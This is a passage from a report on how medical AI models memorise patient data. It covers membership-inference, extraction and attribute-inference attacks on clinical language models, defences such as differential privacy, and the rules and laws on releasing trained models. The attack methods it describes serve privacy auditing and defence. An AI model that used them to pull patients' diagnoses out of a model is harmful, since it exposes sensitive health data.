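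A more convincing test gives the model the same kind of prompt for people whose records were not in the training data, and subtracts:

$$\text{excess disclosure}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{in training data})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not in training data})$$

Medical knowledge helps equally with both groups if they are similar, so any difference should come from memorisation.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested a 49.5-million-parameter model trained on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. Given 320 to 400 tokens of a patient's history, the model predicted the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients in its training data than for patients outside it.

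They also chose 600 patients with depression, half of them from the training data, and prompted the model with just enough of the start of each patient's history to make it unique. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for those outside it. It also appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients never diagnosed with it. An attacker who saw "depression" in the output would therefore learn very little about the patient.

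Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model on histories that each ended with a random label, A or B, which serves the same purpose as a planted DNA sequence. The model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others, a weak but real effect. When they deliberately overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients, the AUC was 1.00, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

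These results are mildly reassuring about Delphi-2M and Foresight, because the model that Stibbe and colleagues tested had far more room to memorise. It has about 220 weights for each patient in its training data, compared with about five for Delphi-2M and four for Foresight. But the results are averages, and a model that had memorised 50 of 228,508 patients would produce almost the same figures.

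### Doctors' notes

Early tests on clinical text found little memorisation. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, after training it on hospital notes. They recovered nothing meaningful, according to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from Llemr, a newer model that answers questions about patient records.

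Larger models that write whole notes have memorised much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals to diagnose disease. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.8%, but its outputs also contained 3,192 identifying details from the records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The count overstates how many patients were exposed, since some of the names probably belonged to doctors who had signed reports.

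Li and colleagues had deliberately left the records identifiable. De-identification would have removed most but not all of these details. They checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that the automatic detection tool had missed (23 were only the patient's sex) and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance abuse.

Stopping training early is not a reliable defence against memorisation. In one medical model, copying of training data had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped training when the model was most accurate would already have a model that copied.

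Ronaghi and colleagues ran the most informative test on notes, because they varied what the attacker knows. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they picked 400 patients, half from the training data and half from outside it. Roughly half of each group had the diagnosis, and they matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They prompted the model to write a note about each patient.

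| What the attacker knows | Mean AUC for patients in the training data | Gap over matched patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the latest visit | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An appointment reminder contains most of the information in the last row. Given the information in that row, the model's AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For matched patients outside the training data, it was about 0.62 and 0.50. The model could therefore partly guess an abortion from age and sex, but it could identify HIV only in patients whose notes it had been trained on.

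This is strong evidence of harmful memorisation, though the attack is less reliable than it looks. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated these AUCs only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, and only about a third of notes across all prompt types mentioned HIV or abortion. When the model attributed HIV to a patient, it was right every time, but nearly half the patients in that test had HIV. There were no false alarms among the roughly 110 people without HIV, but with a group that small, the true rate could still be almost 3%. In a population where 1% have HIV, that rate would produce more false alarms than correct disclosures.

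The experiment was also close to a worst case. The notes still contained patients' names, and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. UK Biobank withholds names and unedited notes from researchers, so nobody could run the same attack on a model trained on its data. The attack is a much greater concern for a hospital that trains a model on its own notes.

Counting copied text can also overstate memorisation. When the model was prompted with appointment details, 36% of the tokens it copied were standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain". Li and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model 500 tokens of a patient's record, and it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 28% of cases. The model did so in 7% of cases before they fine-tuned it on these records.

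### Scans, and the patients an average hides

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs and emergency records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had learned from any given patient and 100 had not. They then compared how confident the two sets of models were about that patient's record. If the confidence scores follow bell curves, the AUC of a likelihood-ratio attack on that record is

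$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for each set. Applied to the invented losses used earlier for Joan's DNA, with the sign reversed because a low loss means high confidence, the formula gives 0.92 for her unusual stretch and 0.56 for the common one.

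In every dataset, the average score over all records was close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing, but a few patients had scores near 1. Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest score among their records, which inflates the results for people with many scans. Even so, with 100 models on each side, chance alone would be very unlikely to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.95.

More capable models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest model, and 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for the other three. Knolle and colleagues attribute this to model capacity, but the last two models used the same architecture and differed in image size (64 and 128 pixels across). The hundredfold jump between them seems to come mostly from the higher resolution, which suggests that custodians should ask about image resolution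 as well as the number of parameters.

The most exposed patients tended to come from groups with few people in the data. Among the most vulnerable 1% of mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common as in the whole dataset, although the models only estimated breast density. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared about 2.3 times as often as expected, and Black patients 1.3 times. Nature Asia includes people with rare diseases among the under-represented groups at greater risk. A model needs to fit unusual records closely to do well on similar patients later, so it is difficult to protect these people without making the model worse for them.

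Some researchers doubt that membership inference matters much. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that if the training data cover only a sample of the population, the target has "plausible deniability", and if they cover everyone, everyone's membership is already known. This argument is persuasive for Foresight, because being in its training data mostly means having lived in England. It is not persuasive for a model trained only on patients with one disease, such as the cancer cohort that *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) uses as an example.

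Image generators can output a whole scan, unlike the models that Knolle and colleagues tested, which output only a probability. Mao and colleagues searched for near-identical outputs, using a method adapted from earlier attacks that recovered training images from diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Similarity is weaker evidence of memorisation in chest X-rays because healthy chests look alike. A fair test would check whether a generated scan is much closer to one training patient's scan than to any scan from comparable patients outside the training data.

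### When a participant becomes a patient

Memorisation can also harm people when nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied how models assess people whose older records helped to train them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on Joan's normal heart tracings from her fifties, and she returns at 65 with a heart attack. If the model has partly memorised her as healthy, it may give the heart attack a lower probability than a model trained without her records would.

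They again compared 100 models trained on each patient's earlier records with 100 trained without them, this time on the patient's later records. Most predictions barely changed, but a few shifted by more than 70 percentage points. Some shifts appeared in heart tracings taken more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The type of model made a large difference, and an older or simpler method was not automatically safer. On emergency records, random forests (which combine many decision trees) gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression.

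Knolle and colleagues found that models trained on patients' earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition when those patients returned, and were more accurate than they should have been when the patients' health had not changed. The researchers measured these effects only on records where they had already detected memorisation, and they chose the split between earlier and later records to include more new conditions. They call the number of missed diagnoses modest, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a working clinic.

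Still, this is a new kind of risk, and locked platforms and output checks don't prevent it. A clinic could avoid using the model on people whose data trained it, but de-identification makes it hard to know who they are. If the effect also occurs in practice, participants would have good reason to want to know about it before agreeing to model training.

### What the defences guarantee

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it only makes less likely |
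|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Nothing about any individual | Copying of repeated passages |
| Limiting queries | A cap on the answers each account receives | Large-scale extraction |
| Differential privacy for each person | A limit on how much one person's data can affect the model | Exposure through relatives' data |
| Federated training | Raw records stay at each institution | Theft of all the records at once |
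| Retraining without a record | The new model contains nothing learned from that record | Exposure through older copies of the model |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually nothing | Recall of the deleted record |

Of these defences, removing duplicates takes the fewest resources. Nemecek and colleagues cite work on ordinary language models in which it cut the output of memorised text about tenfold, though they know of no test on genomic data. It should help with clinical notes, because doctors often copy text from one visit to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. But ten heart tracings from the same person look alike without being duplicates, and deleting nine of them would throw away useful data.

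Query limits work best against attacks that need many attempts, such as generating thousands of images to find a few copies. They do little to protect a particular target. The membership attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs only one prediction for the target's record, and Ronaghi and colleagues generated only one note per patient for each kind of prompt. Query limits also work only while the custodian keeps the weights private.

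### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that gives a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about each person in its training data. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes Joan's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

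$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means training would produce almost the same models with or without Joan's data. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

If $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker who studies the model can multiply the odds that Joan took part by at most $e^\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$, that factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure, compared with 91% for the cautious attack described earlier. With $\varepsilon=10$, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. A claim that a model "uses differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

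Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. At each training step, every record $i$ produces a gradient $g_i$, the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the loss on that record. The developer shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the total. For a batch of $B$ records, the update uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right]$$

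Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. If the clipping limit is $C=1$, a common history with a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged, while a very unusual one with a gradient of length 8 loses seven-eighths of its influence. The method therefore protects unusual patients most, but also makes it harder for the model to learn from them. Each training step adds to the privacy loss, so longer training needs more noise to keep $\varepsilon$ the same.

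It also matters whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. If Joan contributes ten heart tracings and each has a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$, her overall guarantee can be as weak as $\varepsilon=10$. Knolle and colleagues' study of memorisation bias still found significant shifts in many predictions with record-level protection at $\varepsilon=1$. With patient-level protection, they found at most two affected later records in one dataset and none in the other, even at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$. A formal guarantee that weak is worthless, so the protection in practice was much better than the guarantee implied. However, they obtained patient-level protection by keeping only one tracing per patient, so the two methods used different training data.

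Diagnostic accuracy fell as the protection became stronger. Knolle and colleagues think their results overstate how much accuracy is lost to patient-level protection, because discarding all but one tracing per patient also reduced accuracy. Their earlier paper cites research in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy very little. For genomic data, Nemecek and colleagues cite a study that found a measurable loss of accuracy when models predicted people's traits from their DNA. They also report that differential privacy made Belfiore and colleagues' attack less successful but did not prevent it entirely. The loss of accuracy probably depends on the task, and a small average loss could hide a large one for patients with rare diseases. Developers should therefore report accuracy for these patients separately.

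Even a strong differential privacy guarantee covers only the effect of Joan's own data. If her brother also took part, the model may reveal genetic variants they share, and Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that family links weaken the protection. A model can also predict Joan's diabetes from what it learned about other people, which differential privacy is not designed to prevent.

### Federated training

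In federated training, a central server sends the model's current weights to each hospital or biobank, which trains the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes and repeats the process. Nemecek and colleagues cite an experiment that applied this method to UK Biobank and the 1000 Genomes Project. Federated training could let cohorts in different countries train a shared model when their rules forbid them to pool records.

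A model produced by federated training has still learned from every site's records, and it can memorise them as a model trained in one place can. Knolle and colleagues state that federated training gives "no protection" against the attacks they studied. The model updates each site sends can also reveal information about its patients to whoever runs the server. Developers can add clipping and noise to federated training, but any limit on what the model reveals then comes from differential privacy rather than from federation.

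### Machine unlearning

Full retraining after a withdrawal is reliable but takes a lot of computation for large models. Developers can reduce this by dividing the participants in advance into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each and combining the predictions. If a participant withdraws, developers retrain only that group's model. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious problem for a disease that only a few dozen participants have.

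Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to do worse on Joan's record while preserving its performance on others. They are faster but usually come with no guarantee that her record's influence is gone. The developer can test the adjusted model by comparing it with models trained without her. It should do neither much better nor much worse than they do on her record, because unusually poor performance also suggests she was once in the training data. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after the change can compare them, so the deletion itself may draw attention to her.

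Further training on other data does not reliably remove memorised text. Li and colleagues took a model that had memorised passages of clinical guidelines and fine-tuned it to answer medical questions. With long prompts, 87% of the memorised passages they found in either version appeared in both. Memorising guidelines is harmless, but if patient records persist in the same way, a lab that adapts an old model to a new task may pass on the records of people who have since withdrawn.

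## Whether a trained model may leave a secure research environment

Retraining a model after someone withdraws helps only if the custodian knows where every copy is. The surest way to know is to keep the model on the platform where researchers trained it, as the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) does. Its secure research environment holds data from many British cohort studies, linked to other records about the participants. Under its May 2026 policy, no AI model may leave "under any circumstances". Some other secure environments test each model by attacking it and release those that pass.

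### The ban at UK LLC

UK LLC gave its reason for the ban in an earlier version of the policy, from December 2025. A model's weights may contain participants' attributes, which a researcher could accidentally disclose by exporting the model. The ban applies to every type of model and every intended use. UK LLC accepted that researchers might want to test a model on outside data or use it in a clinic, but made no exception for either.

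Researchers may use AI methods on the platform, and UK LLC encourages them to share their code with other users there. The ban covers models rather than findings, so a group can presumably still take out accuracy scores and tables after the usual output check. A group that wants to add AI to an approved project needs ethical approval for "novel or contentious research methods", which means a new application. Because a generative model can predict many outcomes that a group has no approval to study, UK LLC also audits projects regularly, which would have been a useful check on Foresight.

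In December, researchers could also bring a pre-trained model onto the platform with UK LLC's approval, but since May they can't. This rules out most work with foundation models, because few cohorts are large enough to train one from scratch and groups would normally fine-tune an existing one. UK LLC doesn't explain the change. It can't be meant to stop participants' data leaving inside a model, since no model could leave before either. UK LLC says it will probably relax the import rule as the risks become clearer, but doesn't say the same about exports.

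The ban is easy to explain to participants, and it means nobody at UK LLC has to judge a file they can't read. But UK LLC doesn't say what counts as an AI model, so it is unclear, as with NIH's notice, whether the ban covers an ordinary regression. UK LLC promises to keep the policy in line with best practice and names the AI Risk Evaluation Community Group as one source of it, but DARE UK's *Community directory* now lists that group as archived.

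### Why minimum counts don't work for weights

Output checkers rely heavily on counting people. Under FinnGen's *Sandbox download requests*, for example, a histogram may leave if each bar covers at least five people, and a scatter plot if each dot is an average over at least five. Counting works because it limits how much any one person can affect a number. In an average of $n$ people's values,

$$\bar x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

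changing one person's value moves the result by at most $1/n$ of the range of possible values.

Ordinary training doesn't limit one person's influence on a model to $1/n$, even if the model would easily meet a minimum count. Delphi-2M would meet FinnGen's, because each of its weights was learned from 402,799 people, about 80,000 times the minimum. But a model's weights work together, and for a particular prompt they can produce an answer that depends almost entirely on one record. Evo did this when it completed planted sequences it had seen in only one training example. Differential privacy limits each person's influence, so it is the nearest equivalent to a minimum count.

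Counting can fail even for fairly simple models. A decision tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, and a checker can count the patients in each leaf. A random forest combines many trees. Suppose one has learned from 20,000 patients, including Joan, and every leaf holds 20 people. In one tree, Joan shares her leaf with 19 others. If a second tree sorts people in an unrelated way, each of those 19 has about a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing her leaf again, so she is almost certainly the only person in both. Every leaf passes a minimum count of 20, yet two leaves together single her out. (Trees in a real forest tend to resemble one another, which makes the overlap larger, but there are usually far more than two.)

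FinnGen's staff also reject most binary files because they cannot inspect them, which rules out the usual formats for model weights. A group could write the same numbers out as text, but an inspector could open that file and still not be able to tell whether it was safe.

### How a release test works

In 2021, *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* reported that none of the secure environments it studied had mature processes or tools for checking models. The GRAIMATTER project then drew up recommendations for these environments. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* presents the recommendations as a way to support AI training at scale. Some of the same researchers built SACRO-ML, a free set of software tools described in *Safe machine learning model release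 from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose a group wants to export a random forest that will be trained on the records of 20,000 patients. Under the GRAIMATTER recommendations, the check begins before training. Staff set aside the records of similar patients, say 5,000, and never show them to the group. The organisation responsible for the data agrees how much risk it will accept.

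Staff then consider the type of model. Some methods, such as k-nearest neighbours, store patients' rows inside the model, so exporting the model exports the rows. GRAIMATTER recommends using differential privacy or aggregated data to train these models and deep networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data. For a random forest, the risk depends mostly on the settings. The usual software allows a leaf to contain a single patient by default. SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings like this one by comparing them with minimum values, which each environment keeps in a file researchers can't edit.

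Staff then check that the file is in an accepted format and is much smaller than the training data, since a file that large could contain a copy of the data. They read the training code for signs that somebody has hidden records in the model. They also run the model on the patients they set aside, to confirm that it behaves as the group says.

Staff then attack the model. SACRO-ML includes the likelihood-ratio attack and a harsher membership test, in which the attacking program is trained on the model's outputs and the true list of who was in the training data. No real attacker would have that list. Smith and colleagues include the test to estimate the worst case, because staff can't control which attacks people will invent after release. The estimate covers only attacks that use the model's outputs, and someone who has the weights may learn more from them.

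Another test removes one attribute from a patient's record, such as smoking status, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. If no value stands out, the program answers "don't know". Staff compare how often this works for patients in the training data and for those outside it:

$$\text{ARR}(a)=\frac{\text{share of training patients whose attribute } a \text{ is recovered}}{\text{share of other patients whose attribute } a \text{ is recovered}}$$

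If an attack recovers smoking status for 12% of training patients and 8% of other patients, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and the model is leaking information about the patients it was trained on. A ratio of 1 means the model is using general medical knowledge, which applies equally to patients outside the training data.

This ratio is an average, so it can hide the memorisation of a few patients, a recurring problem with averages in this research. If the attack works on 8% of both groups and the forest has also memorised ten more patients, the ratio is only about 1.006. With 5,000 patients for comparison, chance could easily move the ratio by 5%. GRAIMATTER therefore advises staff not to rely on averages alone, and Smith and colleagues chose the likelihood-ratio attack partly because it counts as a success even if it exposes only a few people.

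A person makes the final decision on whether to release a model. At the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, an NHS platform, output checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for changes or refuse it, according to Eastern England SDE (2026). At Dundee, a technical expert attacks the model with full access to its parameters and bases the risk estimate on the worst result. In *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, HIC reserves the right to refuse release whatever the report contains.

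Secure research environments have no agreed threshold for releasing a trained model. SACRO-ML lets each environment set its own, so a model refused release in Dundee might be approved in Cambridge. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. That would at least let staff spend more time on a model trained on data from HIV patients than on one trained on data from patients with sprained ankles.

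### Where the test falls short for foundation models

This procedure suits the random forest well, but foundation models much less well. GRAIMATTER explicitly excluded models that researchers pre-train elsewhere and then adapt inside the secure environment. Most groups would use a foundation model this way, and the risk of memorisation seems greatest when they fine-tune it on a small group of patients.

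The size check is the first to become unreliable. An 8-billion-parameter language model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The 10,000 Yale records that Li and colleagues used would total one gigabyte even if each contained 100 kilobytes of text. A model like theirs fails the check however little it has memorised, because nearly all of its size comes from what it learned before it was trained on hospital records. Foresight would probably pass, but it could still have memorised a few patient histories.

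The attacks also become slow to run. At four days a run, training 100 shadow models of Foresight on the same hardware would take more than a year. The version of SACRO-ML that Smith and colleagues describe tests for membership and missing attributes, but not for whether a generative model will write out a patient's record. For HELICS or a model trained on doctors' notes, staff would need to add extraction tests like those researchers have run on clinical and genomic models.

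A temporary ban seems reasonable for these models, but it is harder to defend for a small regression or a well-behaved random forest, which staff already know how to test. GRAIMATTER's 2022 literature search found no real-world data breach through a trained model. Experiments since then justify caution about large models, but they don't justify applying the same rule to every model.

### The rules at other cohorts

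Several large cohorts either forbid the export of trained models or have no rule written for them. Genomics England, the government-owned company that holds NHS patients' genomes for research, has the clearest position. Under its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers may import a trained model after review, train models inside the environment and export test statistics, but they may not export a model. For other files, the company's *Airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research* describes a committee of staff, some with expertise in machine learning, whose decisions build up a kind of "case law". Our Future Health's *Importing and Exporting Files Through the Airlock* requires staff to inspect every file and compare it with the researcher's description.

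| Cohort | May a trained model leave? | Who decides? | On what test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics England | No | Fixed rule | None for models |
| Our Future Health | No specific rule | Staff, case by case | Re-identification risk and fit with the approved study |
| FinnGen | Not as a binary file | Staff who inspect downloads | At least five people behind each result |
| All of Us Research Program | Only if trained on summary data | Researchers must comply; a board reviews possible violations | No count below 20 in the summary data |

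Genomics England won't approve a project that aims to train a model and then export it, so a group knows before spending a year on the work that it can't take the model out. At Our Future Health, a group might not learn this until the model reaches the airlock, where staff review exports case by case. This approach is more flexible, because staff could release a harmless model that a fixed rule would block. To assess a weights file, though, they would also need something like the Dundee attack report.

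### Querying, sharing and releasing findings

A custodian can keep the weights and let outsiders send queries, much as the TOPMed server does for genotypes. GRAIMATTER recommends a secure web service that controls who may use the model and how often. A cap on queries does little to protect a particular target, so checking users' identities and keeping logs probably matter more. GRAIMATTER also considers putting the model inside hospital software that limits queries, but warns that such limits are relatively easy to hack.

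A custodian can also release the weights only to approved users, as NIH does. These users have signed a contract and would face consequences for breaking it, but the custodian can no longer see what they do with the file. Moving the model between secure environments avoids that problem, since each recipient would use it on a platform with its own airlock. HIC already treats a transfer between two projects on its platform as an export followed by an import, with checks at both stages.

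The strictest option, which medConfidential prefers, is to release only findings. Its example is which patients do better on dexamethasone, the steroid that the RECOVERY trial tested against COVID-19. Doctors can read a finding like that and challenge it. For a model that forecasts each patient's health, such as Delphi-2M, researchers could train a much simpler risk score to imitate the model and export only the score. They would lose some accuracy and still need to test the score for leaks.

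### Validation and use in clinics

A ban on exporting trained models mainly prevents scientists from testing them on different people. Smith and colleagues object that it also prevents other scientists from reproducing results, which slightly overstates the problem, because another approved group could repeat the work on the same platform. Shmatko and colleagues could show that Delphi-2M worked almost as well in Denmark as in Britain only because they could take the weights there. Without the weights, a Danish group could have used the published code to train a new model on Danish records, but this would have tested the method rather than the original model.

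medConfidential's reply, that anyone who can build a model in a secure environment can also test it there, is strongest for Foresight, which learned from nearly everyone in England. Patients held back from training are much like those the NHS would use it on, so a test inside the platform would tell doctors most of what they need to know. UK LLC's participants are volunteers in cohort studies, and a model that predicts well for them may do worse for patients who would never join one. Testing inside the platform also doesn't solve the problem of clinical use, which still requires a copy of the model or a way to query it.

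To test a model on outside data, the custodian could bring the data to the model or send the model to another secure platform. Genomics England already lets models in after review. UK LLC currently doesn't let models in or out, so its researchers can't test their models on Genomics England's patients, and nobody can test an outside model on UK LLC's participants. Letting outside models in again would be the easier change, since UK LLC wouldn't have to release anything learned from its participants except checked results. It could follow HIC's import rules, under which staff scan the model for malware and ask for evidence that it has no embedded data and was trained only on data HIC may host. But a model trained on another cohort's records may be unable to meet that last condition, even when both platforms are secure and the model is only being tested.

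## UK and EU data protection law on research consent and trained models

UK LLC bans the export of models and HIC sometimes allows it. Each sets its own rules, but both are subject to data protection law. A research group needs a lawful basis to train a model on participants' data, and if the weights count as personal data, everyone who later holds them needs one too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, which started as a copy of it, make generous allowances for research. Most of those allowances stop applying when a model becomes a product, unless the model is anonymous.

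### Two kinds of consent

When Joan signed UK Biobank's form, she agreed to take part in a study, as research ethics requires. Consent under the GDPR is a separate concept, one of several legal grounds (lawful bases) on which an organisation may use personal data. In its February 2026 draft *How do the RAS provisions affect the principles and grounds for processing?*, the ICO, the UK regulator, warns researchers not to confuse the two and advises that consent is usually the wrong lawful basis for research. A university or NHS body will normally rely on its public task, and a company or charity on its legitimate interests, as Our Future Health does.

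The main reason not to rely on legal consent is that people can withdraw it at any time, and the organisation must then immediately stop using their data or anonymise them. The ICO says there is no exemption for research, so researchers who could not honour a withdrawal must not rely on consent. UK Biobank confirmed about five withdrawals a day in the month after its breach. If a lab had relied on legal consent and its model's weights had retained participants' data, each of those withdrawals could have obliged it to retrain the model or stop using it.

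Participants have weaker rights when the lawful basis is something other than consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the EU position in the consultation version of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A research organisation can refuse to erase someone's data if erasure would seriously impair the research and it has appropriate safeguards. It can also reject an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. So someone who signed a "consent form" may have less legal power to stop the research than the form's name suggests. The cohort should still keep any promise it made about withdrawal, but that promise comes from the form and not from the law on consent.

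Researchers need a second legal justification, in addition to the lawful basis, to use health and genetic data. In the UK, they can use these data without legal consent if the research is in the public interest and meets the required safeguards. In the EU, they need an EU or national law that permits the research. If no such law exists, the EDPB says they can ask for explicit consent. Member states may also add conditions for genetic data. Two cohorts with identical consent forms could therefore need different permissions to train the same genomic model if they are in different countries.

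### Areas of research and compatible purposes

The GDPR normally requires consent to cover a specific purpose, which is awkward for a biobank because researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data. Recital 33 acknowledges this and allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", in keeping with recognised ethical standards. People should also be able to consent to only some areas of research, or to parts of a project, where the intended purpose allows. But a recital only explains the binding articles, so it has never been entirely clear how far Recital 33 can relax the requirement for a specific purpose.

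The EDPB accepts broad consent as long as researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the consent's lack of detail. It also lets them combine broad consent with dynamic consent for particular projects, so a cohort could add the single question suggested earlier about releasing models.

The term "area of research" still has limits. In discussing how long researchers may keep data, the EDPB rejects storage for "generic scientific research purposes" and requires future projects to be reasonably foreseeable in their field. A model that predicts heart disease should meet this standard easily, but it is harder to meet for a general genomic model that its developers will adapt to whatever proves useful. The EDPB wrote the rule for data storage, and model weights that contain personal data also store those data.

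Under a separate rule, organisations that collect data for one purpose can normally reuse them only for compatible purposes, but the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible. A hospital can therefore use patients' records for research, or give them to a university for research, without having to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. In the EDPB's reading, the university doesn't have to show this either.

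This presumption settles only whether the purposes are compatible. The researchers still need a lawful basis and the second justification for health data. If the original basis was consent or a legal obligation, they often can't rely on it for the new research. Other laws may also restrict how the data is used. Even if Foresight counted as research under the presumption, the government's direction limited use of the GP records to COVID-19 purposes.

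The research provisions also require safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if it is adequate for the purpose, and pseudonymised data otherwise. The EDPB lists further measures that a project may need, including ethical oversight, secure processing environments, privacy-enhancing technology and conditions on later use. A cohort that lets a group train a model on a secure platform, but sets no conditions on what happens to the weights, has applied only some of these measures.

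### The UK's changes in 2026

The UK rewrote several of these rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The main research provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Most of the Act's data protection provisions that were not already in force commenced that day, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

Scientific research now means any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts too, if it is scientific. Public health studies count only if they are conducted in the public interest.

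The Act also moves the idea behind Recital 33 into a binding article. Consent to an area of research is valid if researchers could not fully identify the purposes when they asked for it, if asking in this way fits recognised ethical standards, and if people could agree to only part of the research as far as its purposes allowed. UK Biobank might not meet the last condition, because it told volunteers that they could not agree to some types of research and refuse others, but it could argue that a general resource has to work this way. A cohort has to meet this condition only if it relies on consent as its lawful basis.

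The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance until 5 May and updated its guidance on 18 November. The introduction to the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026) confirms that commercial research can qualify and that consent can cover "broader areas of related research" where researchers follow the relevant ethical and methodological standards. The word "related" is a useful limit for studies of diabetes and heart disease, which are clearly related, but the uses of a model that anybody can adapt to any task have no obvious boundary.

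On reuse, the UK has become stricter than the EU in one respect.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | Recital 33, which explains the law | A binding article with conditions |
| Commercial research | Can qualify if it also aims to add to society's knowledge | Can qualify if it is reasonably described as scientific |
| Reusing data for research | Presumed compatible | Treated as compatible, with safeguards |
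| Reusing data first collected on legal consent | Presumed compatible, but often needs new consent or another lawful basis | Usually needs consent to the new purpose |

The rule in the last row disadvantages cohorts that took the cautious route of asking for consent. Suppose one cohort asked its participants for legal consent to diabetes research, while another relied on legitimate interests. If both now want to train a model of dementia, the second can treat this as a compatible purpose, but the first normally has to ask its participants again. The Act contains no general permission to reuse data collected by consent for one research project in another, although the ICO's February draft tells researchers that they can. The draft is consistent with the Act only if the new project is within the area that participants originally agreed to, in which case it isn't really a new purpose.

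### A cohort-trained model sold as a product

Suppose a British company gets permission to train a disease-prediction model on a cohort's records and plans to sell the model to hospitals, insurers and makers of health apps.

The training could well count as scientific research. Another February draft from the ICO, *What is research related processing?* (2026), proposes four criteria: a scientific objective, scientific method, uncertainty about the outcome and results that others could use. The company needn't publish anything, as long as sharing the knowledge is possible. The draft gives the example of a firm that studies why its face-matching algorithm works less well for some groups, then uses the findings to train the algorithm. The ICO regards this as scientific research, even though the firm is improving its own product.

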